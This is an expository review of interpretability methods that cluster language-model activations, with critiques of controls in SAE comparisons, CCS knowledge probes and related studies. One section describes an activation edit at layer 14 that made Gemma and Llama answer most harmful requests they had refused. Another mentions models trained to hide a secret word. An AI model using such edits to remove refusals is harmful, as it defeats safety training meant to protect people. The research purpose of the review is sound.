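A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, used a guessing game to measure coherence. The researcher recorded nearly 25 million activations at layer 20, ran k-means on a sample of one million to get 64 clusters, and kept splitting these in two until there were 2,048. The first 64 included groups that looked like nouns, verbs, place names and drug codes.

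In each round of the game, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash received two sets of 20 short excerpts, with one token marked in each excerpt. One set came from the members closest to the centre of a single cluster, and the decoy set had one excerpt from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini picked the real cluster about 97% of the time. When the excerpts came from the features of an SAE for the same layer, it was right about 79% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if Gemini guessed whenever it saw no pattern, it recognised about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the features.

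The researcher suggests that the difference may come from how many excerpts were available to choose from. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the 20 excerpts were the best 0.01%. Each of the 65,536 SAE features had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 excerpts were about half of them and included weak and confusing cases. Even with 2,048 clusters, each would have about 5,000 candidates. A fairer comparison would draw 39 random members from each cluster and take the best 20.

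The game also doesn't test whether the clusters have boundaries. Nearby activations tend to come from similar text, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen activation might beat a decoy set just as easily. Running the game on these neighbourhoods would show how much of the 97% depends on the clustering.

Repeated words can make the game even easier. Several of the smallest clusters contained only the word "in", so the judge could recognise one of these by seeing the same word marked 20 times. The researcher also told these clusters apart by where "in" appeared, which was after a verb in one, in medical text in another and at the start of a sentence in a third. Taking the decoys from other "in" clusters would test whether the judge can see those differences too.

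The researcher has not yet repeated the clustering with new seeds or run it on a model with random weights, and lists both controls as future work. The second control matters because SAE features from models with random weights can also score well on interpretability tests.

### Two patched predictions

The same researcher used activation patching, which replaces an activation while the model is running, to test whether the clusters affect Qwen's output. The replacement pointed towards a cluster's centre and was as far from the overall average as the original.

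In the first example, the prompt ended with "import java", and the model normally continued with the name of a standard Java library. The replacement activation came from a cluster of "org" tokens in similar lines of code, and the model then continued with ".jboss.modules", as if the last word had been "org". In the second example, the prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was". Replacing the activation for "was" with the centre of a cluster of sentence-ending full stops made the model begin a new sentence with a capital letter.

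These examples show that a cluster's centre carries enough information about the last token to redirect the model. They don't show that the cluster is a unit the model uses, because the average of any small set of "org" activations might work equally well. Two successes also don't establish how often patching works. A stronger test would patch in the centres of many randomly chosen clusters and compare the effects with those of patching in average activations for the same tokens taken from different clusters.

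### Regions built around single activations

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) clusters activations in another way and applies checks that involve seeds, word counts and shuffled labels. The method processes activations one at a time. The first becomes an exemplar, the fixed centre of a region. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The analyst sets the maximum distance for joining a region, which determines how many regions there are.

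The regions depend on the order of the text because early arrivals become exemplars. Rumbelow built regions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five orders, then paired regions across runs by the cosine between their average directions. A formula based on a region's size and how similar its members are predicted which regions would recur. Regions in the top fifth by this formula had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their partners, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth.

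The formula lets an analyst set aside unstable regions after a single run, but high cosines are not evidence of separate groups. If we cut a circle into eight equal arcs, then cut it again at a random rotation, the centres of matching arcs have an average cosine of 0.97, even though the circle has no separate groups. Rumbelow acknowledges that boundaries are arbitrary where activations are evenly spread.

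To test whether the regions correspond to meaningful concepts, Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled texts to find the region that detected it best, then tested that region on new texts. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Detector | Average score |
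|---|---|
| Direction or classifier fitted to labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Best set of regions | 0.937 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE feature chosen with the same labels | 0.911 |
| SAE feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.755 |

The regions beat the SAE features but were only 0.006 ahead of word counts, so most of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary alone. The last two rows also show how much it helps to choose a feature by its results instead of its description. The test provides little evidence about the regions' boundaries, because it scores a text by how close its tokens come to the region's average direction, whether or not they fall inside the region.

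### Harmful requests and refused requests

In another of Rumbelow's experiments, a reader could easily choose the wrong label. Rumbelow clustered the activations for 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the best layer of each tuned model, 99% of harmful requests in Gemma and 100% in Llama fell in regions that contained no harmless requests.

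The number of regions doesn't explain this by itself, because the tuned models still did better when they had a similar number of regions. In Llama, for example, the share was 87% with 65 regions after tuning and 38% with 59 regions before. Wording is a more serious concern, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. K-means on word counts, with about the same number of clusters, put only 27% of harmful requests in wholly harmful clusters. The models before tuning are a better control because they received the same requests, and their highest figures were 23% for Gemma and 53% for Llama. Shuffling which requests counted as harmful reduced those figures to almost zero, so region size doesn't explain them.

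"Harmful requests" fits the members of these regions better than "refused requests". A reader might choose the second label because tuned assistants refuse most harmful requests. But Llama answered 78 of the harmful requests, and 75 of those were in wholly harmful regions. Gemma answered 34, and 32 of those were in wholly harmful regions.

Rumbelow also changed the activations at layer 14, replacing their component along the harmful regions' directions with the average for harmless regions. Gemma then answered 88% of 32 harmful requests and Llama answered 91%, up from 0% for both. At the layers where harmful and harmless requests were most clearly separated, the same change raised the shares to only 22% and 16%, so clear clusters were a poor guide to what drives the output.

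The control for this experiment is incomplete. Removing an equal number of random directions without replacing them had no effect. This is comparable to removing the harmful part without a replacement, which gave 0% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. A random version of the full replacement would be a fairer control for the 88% and 91% results.

A test with hidden words shows how a reader's knowledge of the answer can affect the result. Other researchers had trained 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that appeared only after this training and listed the words closest to each one. For 17 models, at least one region had the secret word among its top four. Rumbelow counts 19 successes by including "novels" for *book* and "musicians" for *song*, but counting those two requires already knowing the answer. Even for the 17 exact matches,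 a reader without the answer would have to work out which region and which word to choose.

### Clusters that match SAE features

A label looks more credible if a second method finds the same group. *Embryology of a Language Model* described each token by its susceptibilities, one number for each attention head. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this to Pythia-14M and 780,000 tokens in context. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched the graph for groups only weakly connected to the rest of it. They found 510 clusters, which a language model labelled and the researchers reviewed.

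Some of these clusters separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one that marks italics. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. In 30 randomly chosen clusters, Gordon and colleagues found that a single theme usually described more than 90% of the members. The random choice makes this better evidence than hand-picked examples, although the readers chose each theme after seeing the members.

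They then compared the clusters with features from SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model, because no SAEs were available for Pythia-14M. They counted a feature as unusually active at a token if it was near the top of its range for the surrounding 60 tokens, and as matching a cluster if it was unusually active in at least 80% of the cluster's sampled members. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a match. Nearly all the matching features were unusually active less than 5% of the time in other, randomly chosen clusters.

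This baseline is too easy to beat for clusters built around one token. One cluster contains opening brackets after function names, as in "f(". Its matching feature was unusually active in 93% of members and in 4% of the baseline. A feature that responds to every opening bracket could produce similar numbers, because few of the other clusters contain brackets. A stricter baseline would use brackets from elsewhere, such as those in the cluster for multiple-choice options. Gordon and colleagues could also apply the matching rule to random groups of contexts with the same final tokens, to see how far the match rate falls below 51%.

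Rumbelow reports much less overlap with SAE features, but used a different matching rule, which compared the 100 tokens where each region and each feature scored highest. By this rule, about a fifth of 203 regions closely matched an SAE feature. Fewer than 1% of the SAE features closely matched a region, but this figure was bound to be low because 203 regions can't match many of about 14,000 features. Both the 51% and the fifth are hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule used.

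In another check from the susceptibility study, Gordon and colleagues measured how well the clusters held together in five larger Pythia models. The clusters held together better than random groups, which had almost no internal connections. But groups of identical tokens would probably also do better than random groups, so this result doesn't show whether the finer distinctions carry over to the larger models.

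In the second check, the researchers calculated the susceptibilities using plain random changes to the weights instead of changes guided by the model's error. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The guided version therefore picks up distinctions that the random version misses. Both versions used a trained model, so finding out how many clusters depend on training would require testing an untrained copy of Pythia-14M.

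### The features left out as noise

HDBSCAN, unlike k-means, can leave items unclustered. One group of researchers applied it to the directions of SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In every layer of Gemma, it classified more than 90% of the features as noise. In GPT-2, it clustered at most about 35% of the features, a share it reached in only one layer.

The clusters that remained were easy to interpret. One contained 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "Western". Another had features for days of the week and one for "yesterday", and a third had five features for different senses of "side". Chance would hardly ever produce such tight groups in so many dimensions, so they are reasonable evidence that some features are closely related.

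These clusters are not evidence that SAE features in general fall into families. The researchers are suspicious of the method because of the large noise group, which could mean that most features stand alone, or that HDBSCAN's settings are too strict for directions that an SAE pushes apart. Their published maps show only the clustered features, and leaving out everything between the clumps makes the features look more clustered than the full set would. The compass cluster also comes from the first layer, where activations are still close to the token vectors, so the model may have done little to form it.

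### One neuron with several meanings

The best-known case of a failed reading concerns single neurons, but the same mistake can happen with clusters. Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to the last layer of BERT, using the layer's summary activation for each of about 625,000 sentences. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, two Wikipedia collections, and novels.

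Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to ones about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have suggested a clear label that the other two contradicted.

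To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for some direction or sentences drawn at random.

| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
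| Ten at random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a visible pattern was not evidence that BERT uses a neuron for a concept. Each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, who ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 in the number of patterns they found per direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each source occupies its own part of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common. In the Quora data, the most isolated 1% of questions made up 48% of the top examples, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those questions.

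Results from the second dataset and the random directions overturned the original claim that a shared pattern in a neuron's top examples reveals what the neuron encodes. But for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased, in all four sources. If the order were random and independent in each source, this would happen in about one in 13 million pairs. BERT therefore has directions that keep some meaning across datasets, though the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

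The groups of similar sentences were real too, but they belonged to neighbourhoods in the space, not to the neuron. This matters for the guessing game with Qwen, where the excerpts were also close neighbours. Reading a cluster's members in a second collection of text would be a simple check on its label.

### Knowledge, bananas and sheds

The next case involves a label with higher stakes, because it concerns finding out what a model knows without relying on what it says. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each question, CCS gives the model one text that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". It then trains a probe to estimate the probability, p₊ or p₋, that each text is true. No one tells the probe the right answers. It only has to minimise, on average,

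[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. The reasoning was that few things other than knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both loss terms to 0 by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe that tracks whether a question has more than ten words can do this by giving p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for long questions and the reverse for short ones. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could express it, so they turned to experiments.

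In the first, the model had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They tested CCS, k-means with two clusters, and a split along the main direction of variation (PCA). On the language model Chinchilla, all the methods had done well with the ordinary prompts. With the extra words, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. K-means and PCA mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

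A more realistic version replaced the random words with the opinion of an invented character, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, Alice always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, and the model had to predict a case where she hadn't yet answered. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for companies, while k-means and PCA mostly gave the correct topic.

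The results also varied with the model and data. A version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions was less affected by the extra words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was clear. On one topic-classification dataset, k-means and PCA found the right answer in Chinchilla despite the added "banana" and "shed", because the topic was the more prominent distinction.

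Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could instead be detecting whether the last word of the prompt repeats the word Alice used. Both explanations predict the same answers in this experiment, but having Alice express her view in different words, such as "Alice loved it", would help distinguish them.

### Why the distractor wins, and a way to remove it

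It may seem odd that the extra word matters at all, since both texts in a pair end with the same one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the word changes how the model represents the difference between "positive" and "negative". The difference between the two activations in a pair is then roughly

d = s + r ± t

where s is the usual difference between the two answers, r depends on whether the extra word is "Banana" or "Shed", and t depends on whether the review is positive. The usual method subtracts the average of d over all prompts. This removes s but leaves half the difference between the two values of r.

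Suppose the remaining part of r has size 2, t has size 1, and the two are perpendicular. The prompts then form four equal groups, at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Dividing them by the extra word leaves an average squared distance of 1 from the cluster centres, while dividing them by sentiment leaves 4. K-means therefore divides them by the extra word, which is a real grouping wrongly labelled "knowledge".

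Laurito and colleagues use clustering to remove the distractor. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the information about the correct answer and keep that about the extra word. They cluster the averages with HDBSCAN and subtract the mean separately within each cluster. In the example, this removes s and r and leaves only t. The table shows accuracy on the language model Mistral-7B. The last column comes from a probe trained with the correct answers.

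| Prompt | Method | Usual normalisation | Normalised by cluster | Trained with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| True-or-false claims, plain wording | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Same claims, with "Professor Smith" | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

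The new normalisation helps a great deal with random words and helps CCS with Alice's opinion, but it does not help with the wording of the prompt. With or without it, accuracy on the same claims was higher when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful professor. A probe for what the model knows should not depend on such wording. The method also assumes that the averages contain no information about the correct answer, which Laurito and colleagues say needs further study.

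Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractor effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, although most still failed to find the sentiment. They couldn't reproduce the result of the experiment with Alice and the companies on any of three models, because both kinds of normalisation gave high accuracy. The strength of a distractor so depends on the model, but they agree that a prominent irrelevant feature can mislead these probes.

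The claim that consistency singles out knowledge no longer stands. The information is present, since probes trained with the correct answers did well even with distractors. Farquhar and colleagues think pairs of contrasting prompts may still be useful for studying models. But an analyst who finds two clean clusters of activations still needs outside evidence about which distinction they represent.

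### Different readers, different explanations

The methods tested on planted groups assume that a person can look at a cluster of a model's errors and work out where the model fails. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this assumption and found that different users formed different hypotheses from the same cluster. It also warns against judging a method by how many images match a common description, because a description can fit a cluster without identifying a real weakness.

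Suppose a cluster contains 20 photographs of dogs that a model has misclassified. In 18 of them the dog is in snow, and in 17 it faces away from the camera. One reader might conclude that the model fails on snow, and another that it fails on dogs seen from behind. Both descriptions fit the cluster well, so looking at more of its photographs won't show which is right. New photographs of dogs facing the camera in snow and dogs facing away on grass could, as long as they include ones the model classifies correctly.

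The tools can still be a useful source of hypotheses. The study suggests using disagreement between users to consider a wider range of possible errors. The same approach would work for clusters of neurons or features. Several people or language models could label a cluster independently, and the analyst could then look for new inputs on which the labels give different predictions.
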